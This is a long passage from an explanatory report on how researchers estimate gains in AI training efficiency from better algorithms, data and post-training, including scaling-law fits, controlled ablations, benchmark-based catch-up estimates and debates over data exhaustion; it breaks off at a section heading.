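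Researchers can compare old and new training methods on the same modern chips, usually with small models. This measures how much more efficiently the new method uses compute at that size, but the gain may be larger or smaller in a full-sized run. A trained model also depends on its training data, whereas a SAT program needs only the problem it is given. Developers often change chips, algorithms and data together. Testing every mix of old and new versions would require eight combinations, and the value of any one change could depend on the other two.

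## Gains from better algorithms

To measure the compute-efficiency gain of a new training method, researchers train models of several sizes with both the old method and the new one, then plot loss against training compute for each method. The gain at a given loss is the compute the old method needs to reach it divided by the compute the new method needs.

Suppose the old method follows the curve in the earlier example about OpenAI's code, where each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the avoidable loss. The table shows how much compute, in arbitrary units, this method and two hypothetical improvements to it need to reach three levels of loss.

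| Loss | Old method | Method A | Gain from A | Method B | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 10 | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.76 | 100 | 25 | 4 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.72 | 1,000 | 250 | 4 | 125 | 8 |

With method A, 25 units of compute do as much as 100 did before, so the effective compute is 25 × 4 = 100. On a graph with a logarithmic compute axis, A's curve is the old curve moved to the left. B's curve is steeper than the old one, so its gain depends on scale. A developer who compared A and B only on small models would choose A and waste compute on a large run. Sometimes the gain has no finite value. If the old method could never get below 0.75, no amount of compute would bring it to 0.72.

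Most published estimates either assume every improvement works like A or use too little data to tell whether that is true, as Anson Ho explains in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI.

### Early estimates from image recognition

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt popular open-source models to measure how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They found that the amount had fallen 44-fold by 2019 (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024), halving every 16 months.

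The answer depends heavily on the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated halving times for different levels of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs:

- 60% accuracy: 7.7 months
- 80%: 6.7 months
- 84%: 5.4 months
- 88%: 0.67 months

The last figure would mean that the compute needed falls about 250,000-fold a year. Only the newest models could reach 88%, so the estimate probably rests on a few models released close together, and one unusually efficient or inefficient model can change it greatly. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore preferred to fit a single equation to the performance, compute, data and date of many models at once. They found that the compute needed halved about every nine months.

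### A halving every eight months

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard sets of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They started from a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. The middle term is the error from having too few weights, and the last is the error from having too little data.

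To add progress over time, they multiplied N and D by factors that grow every year:

L = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

where t is the number of years since some starting date. If a is 0.40, for example, a model with a given number of weights performs a year later as if it had 1.49 times as many. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate a + b, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years. With a = 0.40 and b = 0.64, that would be 0.67 years, or eight months.

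The estimate from the real data was also about eight months, or a 2.8-fold saving each year. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others. Their preferred version accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out results.

Ho and colleagues also calculated that, if the trend held throughout, progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth as much as 22,000 times more compute. This total is very sensitive to the halving time. They used an unrounded estimate of about 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 halvings in nine years. Eight months would give 13.5 halvings and a total of about 12,000. They warn that they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

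The published version widens the preprint's range for the halving time from 5 to 14 months to 2 to 22 months. Over nine years, halving every 22 months would give a 30-fold gain, while halving every two months would give a gain of about 18 quadrillion-fold. The researchers are sceptical of the fast end of the range.

The range widened mainly because the headline estimate now covers more versions of the equation. In the preprint, it matched the preferred version alone, which gave 8.4 months with a range of 4.5 to 14.3. The published headline matches the pooled results of all the versions, with a median of 7.5 months and a range of 1.7 to 22.5. Ho and colleagues report that the preferred version alone now gives 6.1 months, with a range of 3.3 to 11.3. The wider range therefore includes differences between versions as well as the uncertainty within each one. According to Ho's newsletter, the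 newer range also reflects updated data.

Some problems would remain even with a narrower range. Compute and algorithms improved together, so their effects are hard to separate. The method also cannot separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, and the researchers who tested the models did not all divide text into tokens the same way.

### Testing improvements one at a time

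If algorithms really became 22,000 times as efficient, researchers should be able to find the inventions responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for them with experiments on small language models. They took a modern model with 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

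Most changes made little difference. Schedules for lowering the learning rate during training differed in efficiency by less than 5%. Simplifying the step that keeps the network's numbers in a manageable range raised efficiency by 9%, but moving that step earlier in each layer raised it by 87%. A newer formula for how units respond to their inputs raised it by 17%, and a newer way of encoding each token's position raised it by 44%.

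These gains do not simply multiply. The separate efficiency gains from four improvements multiply to about 3.5-fold, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four together, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, because the other parts do not suit it, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are.

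They then compared the modern model with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps information from the text in a fixed-size memory. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which can look back at every earlier token directly. At this small size, the modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. Even after including estimates from other research for better data, better tokenizers and a newer design called mixture of experts, the total gain was only about 60-fold. That left a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

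### The transformer's growing advantage

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by training larger models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM when it used about 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient when it used 3 × 10^16. Between those two points, the transformer's loss fell from 5.3 to 4.4. This improvement took 30 times as much compute with the transformer and about 124 times as much (30 × 26 / 6.3) with the LSTM.

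If the advantage keeps growing at the same rate, it follows a power law:

gain = 26 × (C / (3 × 10^16))^0.42

where C is the transformer's training compute. The exponent is ln(26/6.3) / ln 30. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.6. At 10^23 FLOP, the transformer would be about 14,000 times as efficient as the LSTM.

In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues calculated a total gain of 21,400-fold for a slightly larger run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. This included a doubling from mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token. The formula above would give about 37,000-fold under the same conditions. Their total may be lower because they fitted their curves to many training runs, not just two points, and a small change in slope makes a large difference over such a wide range.

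Using a statistical approach, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer gave a 7.2-fold saving in compute, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. Their central estimate at 10^22 FLOP was 6.6-fold, whereas Gundlach and colleagues first estimated a 725-fold gain from an early transformer for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues assumed in their equations that a transformer removes the same percentage of the avoidable loss at every size, so their estimate could hardly grow with scale.

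### The Chinchilla correction

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. According to DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, however, the numbers of weights and tokens should grow at the same rate. DeepMind demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla, and this advice led to the rule of about 20 tokens per weight.

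A simplified version of the law shows how the wrong balance of weights and data wastes compute. Suppose the avoidable loss is 1/N^(1/3) + 1/D^(1/3), in units where the best split is N = D, and the budget allows N × D = 1. A balanced model has an avoidable loss of 1 + 1 = 2. With three times as many weights and a third of the data, the loss is 0.69 + 1.44 = 2.14, which a balanced model could reach with about 67% of the compute. With ten times as many weights and a tenth of the data, the loss is 0.46 + 2.15 = 2.62, which a balanced model could reach with about 20% of the compute.

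The wrong rule takes developers further from the best balance as their models grow, so correcting it saves more compute in larger models. Ho and colleagues estimated that the correction reduced the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.7 for leading models in 2023, and almost ten for their projected run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

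The mistake was easy to miss because it had little effect until models became very large. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later research traced it partly to the small models in the original experiments and to the decision not to count some of their weights.

The first version's total gain of 21,400 is the product of three factors: 846 from the change from the LSTM to an early transformer, almost 10 from the Chinchilla correction, and about 2.6 from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the first two account for 91% of the gain.

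### Progress without new ideas

If most of the gain came from two scale-dependent ideas, measured progress can continue for years after algorithms stop improving. Suppose a company adopts the transformer in 2018 and then changes only the amount of compute it uses. As its models grow, LSTMs need increasingly more compute to match them. A researcher who compares the models with LSTMs will record steady algorithmic progress, although the algorithm hasn't changed.

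The measured rate of progress depends on which method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all built in the same way. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so growth against that baseline is zero. A forecaster who extended the 63% trend would correctly predict how future models compare with LSTMs but would not learn whether they will improve on today's methods.

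Small models also benefited much less. At 10^18 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would bring with hardware performance doubling every two years. The companies with the most compute have therefore gained the most from research on algorithms.

If a method's value depends on compute, slower growth in compute would also reduce the gains from methods. That would weaken premise 3 of the no-regression argument, which lists methods and chips separately, as if progress in one could make up for a slowdown in the other.

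*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the dependence with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there is not enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. In a world like this, AI researchers that invented thousands of new methods would soon stop making progress unless their company also bought more chips. Cotra's estimate of how much AI help would double Anthropic's pace assumed that growth from better methods could simply be added to growth from compute, which is the assumption this model drops.

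The paper says that Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the usual way of separating algorithms from compute is wrong. Their experiments are too small to justify that word.

### How far the curve can be trusted

None of the LSTMs in those experiments used more than 10^17 FLOP, but the results describe models at 10^23 FLOP. In his newsletter, Ho objects that this means "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The transformer's advantage could grow at a different rate at larger scales. If the exponent in the power law fell from 0.42 to 0.30 beyond the tested range, the advantage at 10^23 FLOP would be about 2,400-fold instead of 14,000-fold.

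Gundlach and colleagues later revised their figures. In the revision, the transformer's measured advantage is 7.9-fold at the smaller scale and 29-fold at the larger one. Both figures are higher than before but closer together, so the same extrapolation gives an advantage of only about 9,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. The estimated total up to 2023 fell from 6,930 to 3,360, and a check of the assumptions produced figures from 485 to 35,860.

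The LSTM might also have done better with different settings. Developers have spent years finding good settings for large transformers, while few people have tried to scale up LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues followed advice from 2017 for most settings, but they found that switching off dropout, a recommended technique, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They concede that even better settings could shrink the gap. On the other hand, they trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers have a larger advantage on long texts, so the experiment may understate what transformers contributed.

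Other evidence does not settle whether better algorithms make the curve steeper. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which the transformer's curve was steeper than the LSTM's, and another of translation models that found little difference between designs. Ho and colleagues' equation predicted the results about as well with a slope that changed over time as with a fixed one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, had too few suitable models to test the question.

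Scale-dependence can't explain everything either. Ho points out that models improved over the year before his newsletter without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is a more likely reason.

### When companies differ in skill

The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025) shows in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can badly distort the result.

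Two companies might reach the same loss in the same year, one with excellent methods and 1 trillion tokens of data, the other with poor methods and 10 trillion. A statistician who does not know that their methods differ in quality will conclude that ten times as much data makes no difference. Because data then seems to do little, the statistician's equation will attribute the improvement that came from growing datasets over the years to algorithms.

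The size of the error depends on β, the exponent for data. In a simplified version of the equation, the rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss, with data held constant, divided by β. If that fall is 0.04 and β is 0.04, the rate is 1.0, so a given amount of data becomes 2.7 times as useful each year. If β is really 0.37, the rate is 0.11, and data becomes 11% more useful a year.

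Those are roughly the two values in the research. Ho and colleagues' data gave a β of around 0.04, while controlled experiments that kept the methods the same gave about 0.37. Whitfill therefore first guesses that the estimate of progress was about nine times too high, which would mean that compute requirements halve every six years, not every eight months. Whitfill stresses that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

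The bias can also go the other way. If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, the equation overstates the contribution of data and understates that of algorithms. In a simulation where the true rate of progress was 45% a year, Whitfill estimated 93% when better methods tended to go with less data, and 16.5% when they tended to go with more.

One solution Whitfill suggests is an experiment in which the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran such an experiment, so differences between companies cannot have affected their measurements, but they used very small models.

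### Catching up with a known result

Newer estimates that use benchmark scores are much higher. Scher (2025), in a LessWrong post titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match a leading model falls. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of the line through these models gives the yearly reduction in compute.

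The median saving was 16-fold a year (a halving time of 2.9 months), while a weighted average of the logarithms gave about 60-fold (2 months). As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one did better with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold saving per year.

The results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The fastest line began with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score band with far less. The difference in compute reflects the two companies' choices more than a week of discoveries. In the comments, a critic argued that wasteful models such as Grok 3 had driven the whole result. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another suspect model, the average fell only to 44-fold a year, and the median stayed at 16-fold.

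Other objections are harder to answer with a recalculation. Developers may have trained newer models more directly for the benchmarks, and many of these models reason at length before answering. Reasoning saves training compute partly by using more inference compute, which Scher did not count. The index also favours recent models because it includes tasks that nobody was training for two years earlier.

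Catching up is also easier than leading, because followers know that the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. The compute that followers need can therefore fall 60-fold a year even if what a leading company can do with a fixed amount of compute improves much more slowly. Taking other research into account, Scher estimates that the compute needed to catch up falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

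*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a similar comparison, with a central estimate of tenfold a year and results ranging from twofold to 400-fold. The paper's main method gives an estimate of sixfold a year. Scher notes that this method uses only 12 of Meta's Llama models to work out how much compute alone improves a score, and an error in that step affects every later result.

### Adding up the inventions

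Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists what has changed to try to avoid both long extrapolations and noisy trends. Byrnes thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% each year. This estimate allows up to threefold for mixture of experts, 1.5-fold for the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and twofold for inventions they left out.

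Some important advances do not fit into this total. Methods for handling much longer texts made new uses possible, but Byrnes found no good way to express their value as a saving in compute. Other advances help a program make better use of particular chips. These can save a lot of money, but the savings are limited because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time.

Efficiency gains can also be counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because of delays in the connections between them. Its engineers fix the problem and return to 60%, making training 1.5 times as efficient. An outsider sees only that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. Anyone who counts the 1.5-fold gain as algorithmic progress and also counts the full growth in compute has therefore counted the gain twice. Byrnes suspects that such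 double counting partly explains why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the yearly gain was about fourfold.

As a test, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold saving in seven years. The cost halved about every nine months, close to Ho and colleagues' figure for compute. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

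6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

On these figures, learning algorithms improved by only 26% a year. But Byrnes chose the four numbers to be plausible and to give the right product, rather than measuring them. Other combinations would fit just as well. Byrnes also admits having no experience training language models.

### A best guess for 2026

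Ho's 2024 paper estimated that the training compute needed for a given ability fell 2.8-fold a year. He now thinks it falls about tenfold a year. The new figure includes post-training, which the old one left out, and the gains from better data. It is very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold a year.

One comparison gives him some confidence in the lower part of that range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but scored much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The older GPT models show how much extra compute the same improvement would have needed, which implies that the compute required fell two- to fivefold a year.

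The tenfold figure is harder to reconcile with the history of algorithms. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so at a constant tenfold gain per year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two designs are not very different. Either the rate was lower for most of those years, or much of the gain did not come from new algorithms. Ho suspects that better data contributed, as did older ideas that help more at larger scales, but he is not sure that these explain the full gain.

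## Gains from better data

Developers can also make training more efficient by improving the data, without changing the network or buying a single chip.

### How developers improve a dataset

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 300 billion web pages. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its size at over 100 trillion tokens, several times more than most models learn from. Developers first extract the readable text from each page's code. Careless extraction leaves menus and buttons in the middle of sentences. They then remove duplicates. A page that appears 100 times uses 100 times as much compute as one that appears once, and it encourages overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on new text.

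Next come the filters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several standard ones to a random sample of Common Crawl and measured how much text each of them kept:

- only pages in English: 28.2%
- only pages without much repetition: 45.3%
- only pages with at least two very common English words, such as "the": 50.4%
- all of these and some similar rules: 13%
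- all of the rules, removal of duplicates and a trained quality classifier: 2.1%

The classifier is a small, fast model that scores every page. Using a large language model to rate billions of pages would cost too much, so developers often have it rate a sample and train the small model to predict the large model's ratings, as *TBDFiltering* (2026) explains.

A good page for learning mathematics may be useless for learning history, so *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) defines a page's quality by its similarity to benchmark questions. Its method converts 10 million web pages and the practice questions of ten benchmarks into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. It ranks the pages by their closeness to any of the questions, trains a classifier on the ranking, and uses the classifier to select the top tenth of the whole collection.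 Models trained on the selected pages needed 2.1 times less compute to match the benchmark scores of models trained on a strong existing dataset, and 4.7 times less to match those of models trained on unfiltered data.

Some of that gain came from tailoring the data to the benchmarks, since the models did best on the benchmarks used to select the data and lost some broader ability. But when the researchers chose pages by their similarity to 39 other benchmarks, the models still did at least as well on the original ten as models trained on the existing datasets.

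Developers also choose the mixture, meaning the share of training data that comes from each kind of text. Suppose a company has 1 trillion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of books, so books are about 5% of the total. If the company wants books to make up 25% of a 400-billion-token training run, it has to train the model on every book twice.

### Text written by models

Language models can rewrite poor web pages as clear prose or as questions and answers. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights to test whether this helps. In the longer training runs, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web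 text, and training on generated textbooks alone was clearly worse. Generators with more than about 8 billion weights did not reliably produce better training text.

The baseline was unfiltered web text, so good filtering might have achieved part of the same gain. The speed-up also doesn't count the computation needed to generate the synthetic text. Larger models tolerated a high share of synthetic text less well, so these figures may not hold for the biggest systems. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of model collapse with rewritten text, though the textbook mixtures showed some of the predicted symptoms.

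In distillation, a student model learns to match the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Ordinary text shows only which word came next. After "She poured the tea into the", for example, the text might continue with "cup", while the teacher might give "cup" a probability of 0.6, "mug" 0.25 and "pot" 0.05. From these probabilities, the student also learns which other words would have made sense.

Distillation can save a lot of compute. Ho's Epoch AI newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold saving for anyone who already has BERT, but training both models takes 103% of the compute needed for BERT alone. Distillation thus does more to reduce the compute needed for existing abilities than to set new records, and it helps explain why followers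 can catch up so quickly.

### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. These forecasters usually measure how much of the improvement comes from compute and attribute the rest to algorithms, without a separate category for data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, whose design and training set-up are almost identical to those of the much older Llama 2. Qwen3 is far more capable, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models.

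Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the 20th century. A child whose parents have prepared them for an exam since birth will outscore an equally gifted child who has never seen an exam. By the same reasoning, Llama 2 is probably better than Qwen3 at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

Spending on data is consistent with the argument. According to Ho's newsletter, the data-labelling company Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including training environments for reinforcement learning. But Millidge writes mainly from experience and offers few measurements. He also makes an exception for reinforcement learning on reasoning, which he considers a major algorithmic advance. He suspects that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

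Ho agrees that better data may account for most of the gain, but some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found extremely fast progress.

In an online discussion of Millidge's argument, one reader cited Gundlach and colleagues' experiments as support. The first version of their paper left a factor of about 3.2 unexplained, which might be due to data. Fogelson, a coauthor, replied that they did not claim that data must account for this factor, or that it explained the growth in capabilities more broadly. Better tokenizers or many small inventions could also account for the factor.

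The remainder doesn't put an upper limit on the value of data either. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed kind of text, whereas much work on data aims to improve performance on tasks. A collection of worked mathematics problems could greatly raise a model's exam score while barely changing its loss on web pages. Their later, lower estimate would leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained, but that remainder would be no more informative about data than the first.

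When published models differ in both data and methods, their scores alone can't show which made the difference. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's essay about algorithmic progress, points out that DeepMind's Gopher (2021) did as well as two families of 2023 models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, although the 2023 models had used about ten times as much compute. The comment attributes this to better methods, since none of the developers used distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher had learned from about 20 times as many books. DeepMind may also have had better methods that it kept secret.

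### Seven years of data and methods in a grid

Millidge suggested a direct test of training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute, and bet that data would matter more. An experiment published in September 2026 did this with public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. It used one model recipe, meaning the network's design and training settings, and one text dataset for each year. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest was UltraFineWeb, which is drawn from crawls of the whole web and filtered by a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

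The experimenters trained models with five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and at each budget looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text. All the models used the same tokenizer. The experimenters compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because each collection has its own kind of text and comparing loss would have been unfair.

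When efficiency was compared at equal scores instead of equal loss, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain at the largest budget and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. That is 1.51-fold a year for data and 1.24-fold a year for recipes.

The experimenters also trained models with all 49 combinations of recipe and data at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They predicted each score by starting with the overall average and adding one number for the recipe and one for the data. If a newer recipe adds 2 points and newer data adds 5, the two together should add 7. This rule accounted for 88% of the variance in the scores, so most improvements in data seem to help regardless of the recipe.

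In terms of compute, however, the two gains together come to less than their product. If they were independent, gains of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold would multiply to 44-fold. When the experimenters measured the whole change from 2019 to 2025 at once, they found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Noise in the scores may explain some of the gap, but the two gains may also overlap, with better data and better recipes partly making up for the same weaknesses.

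Some newer datasets and recipes did worse than older ones. Models trained on the Pile, a collection from 22 sources that include medical papers, patents and computer code, scored lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Most of the benchmarks use ordinary English prose, so learning from patents may not have helped much. A test of programming or law could have reversed the order. The NeoX recipe also scored below the older GPT-2 recipe at the largest budget, although it scored higher at smaller budgets and had a lower loss on another set of text.

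The experimenters acknowledge several limits to the study. Each cell of the grid comes from a single training run, so chance affects individual scores, though the main comparisons used at least three runs. They tuned little besides the learning rate, and choosing different recipes or datasets to represent each year could have changed the result. The largest budget was about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's.

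### What changes at larger scale

The experimenters think that the main value of research on models was to make large training runs possible, not to save compute in small ones. As networks and computer clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or take too long to be practical. A method that prevents a run from failing at 10^25 FLOP may have no measurable benefit at 10^19. The 3.7-fold figure leaves out most of that value and also misses efficiency gains that grow with scale, such as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

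The 12-fold gain from data may be smaller in large models. A small network can store only a little of what it is trained on, so it benefits greatly from carefully selected text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10^20 FLOP of training compute, and projects that the best share rises to 30% at 10^23 FLOP.

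Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset is best when compute is unlimited. They trained models repeatedly on a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model did better with most of the filters, but models with at least 330 million weights eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. Adding documents with their words in random order even helped the larger models after enough training, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared close together.

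The junk here was mixed with better text from the start. In the experiment where junk posts damaged finished chatbots, the junk was the last thing the models learned from before instruction tuning, which may explain the different results. Mohri and colleagues also expect plausible falsehoods to harm models of any size, since a model repeatedly trained on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it.

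They estimate that, for their full collection of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would beat one popular filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times Grok 4's training compute. They extrapolated this from samples at least 24,000 times smaller than the full collection. Filtering should remain worthwhile for some time, but its advantage may shrink as training runs grow, so the leading models may not get the 12-fold gain seen in the small experiment.

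### How much text is left

Most of the datasets in the grid experiment are selections from the same web archive. Developers can keep improving the selection only until they have found the best one. After that, they need more text or a way to learn more from the text they have.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It gave an 80% chance that developers would be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how many tokens developers train on per weight. 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion weights at 20 tokens per weight, but only 500 billion weights at 600 tokens per weight, the ratio that Mohri and colleagues take from DeepSeek V4.

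In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, which was too early. They raised their estimate of the stock about fivefold after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific papers. They raised it by another factor of two to five because models can learn from the same text more than once.

However, the supply of text grows much more slowly than the demand. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites annual growth of 3% for web text and fourfold for pretraining compute. If developers increase weights and tokens in proportion, fourfold growth in compute requires twice as much text each year.

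A company that runs out of text can still build larger models, but with diminishing returns. In the simplified scaling law from the previous section, the avoidable loss is 1/N^(1/3) + 1/D^(1/3), which is 2 when N and D are both 1. If D stays at 1, even an infinitely large model has an avoidable loss of 1. Raising both N and D to 8 gives the same loss and takes 64 times the original compute. Enlarging the model alone can therefore never reduce the loss more than a 64-fold increase in compute that scales model and data together. With a realistic version of the law, Villalobos and colleagues put the limit at roughly 100-fold.

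### Learning more from the same text

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that training a model on the same text up to four times is almost as good as training it on new text, but that the benefit falls quickly with further repeats. With too many repeats, the model overfits and its loss on new text rises.

Better training settings can postpone that point. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion weights by making repeated passes over the same billion tokens. With ordinary large batches, the loss on new text was lowest after eight passes. With smaller batches, it was lowest after 20, probably because each update then depends on fewer examples and is noisier, which makes memorising harder. Splitting the text at different places on each pass and penalising some large weights increased the number of useful passes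 to 32. The best loss fell from 3.124 to 2.946.

The method is slow because smaller batches mean more updates, and each update can start only after the previous one finishes. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result.

Kim and colleagues limited their training data to 200 million tokens but did not limit compute. Penalising large weights up to 30 times as strongly as usual prevented larger models from overfitting. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped even more. They estimate that combining the two techniques, with very many very large models, would match the best result of the standard method with 5.17 times less data. Distilling eight models into one of the same size as each of them kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so most of that benefit does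 not require running several models. Kim and colleagues expect the data saving to hold with more data, but the stock of public text is about 1.5 million times as large as the sample in their main experiment.

### Data better than any human could write

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes having too little data from lacking data of the right quality or coverage. A company may have plenty of text but no excellent solutions to hard problems, or no record of how people do a particular job. Forethought asks whether such shortages would stop an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next.

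Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once AI surpasses the best human experts. Until then, developers can filter out bad text or pay experts to demonstrate their skills. After that, there would be nobody better to copy, so AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves, for instance by thinking for longer. They would also lack training data about their own inventions. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written many explanations of it and programs that use it, and no such material would exist for a new architecture that replaced it.

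These problems would slow every step, but each step could still be shorter than the last. If three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time. The calculation assumes that the extra difficulty stays the same at every step, but it could grow. The argument also depends on AI systems becoming able to learn from much less data, and nobody has yet shown how.

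Forethought accepts that limited data is already reducing the gains from pretraining and that it held back progress in 2025, though reinforcement learning made up for it. Cotra and Denain measured a faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026, which suggests that a shortage of text has not stopped pretraining from improving. But OpenAI has not published its models' training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it found more human writing, generated new text or used the text it already had more effectively.

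## Gains from post-training and from computing longer at answer time

A company that runs short of text can still improve a model after pretraining by rewarding it for correct answers. Since late 2024, this kind of training has taught models to reason at length, and the capability scores of OpenAI's models rose quickly while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Part of the gain is stored in the weights, and the rest requires extra computation that adds to the cost of every answer.

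### Learning from answers that a program can check

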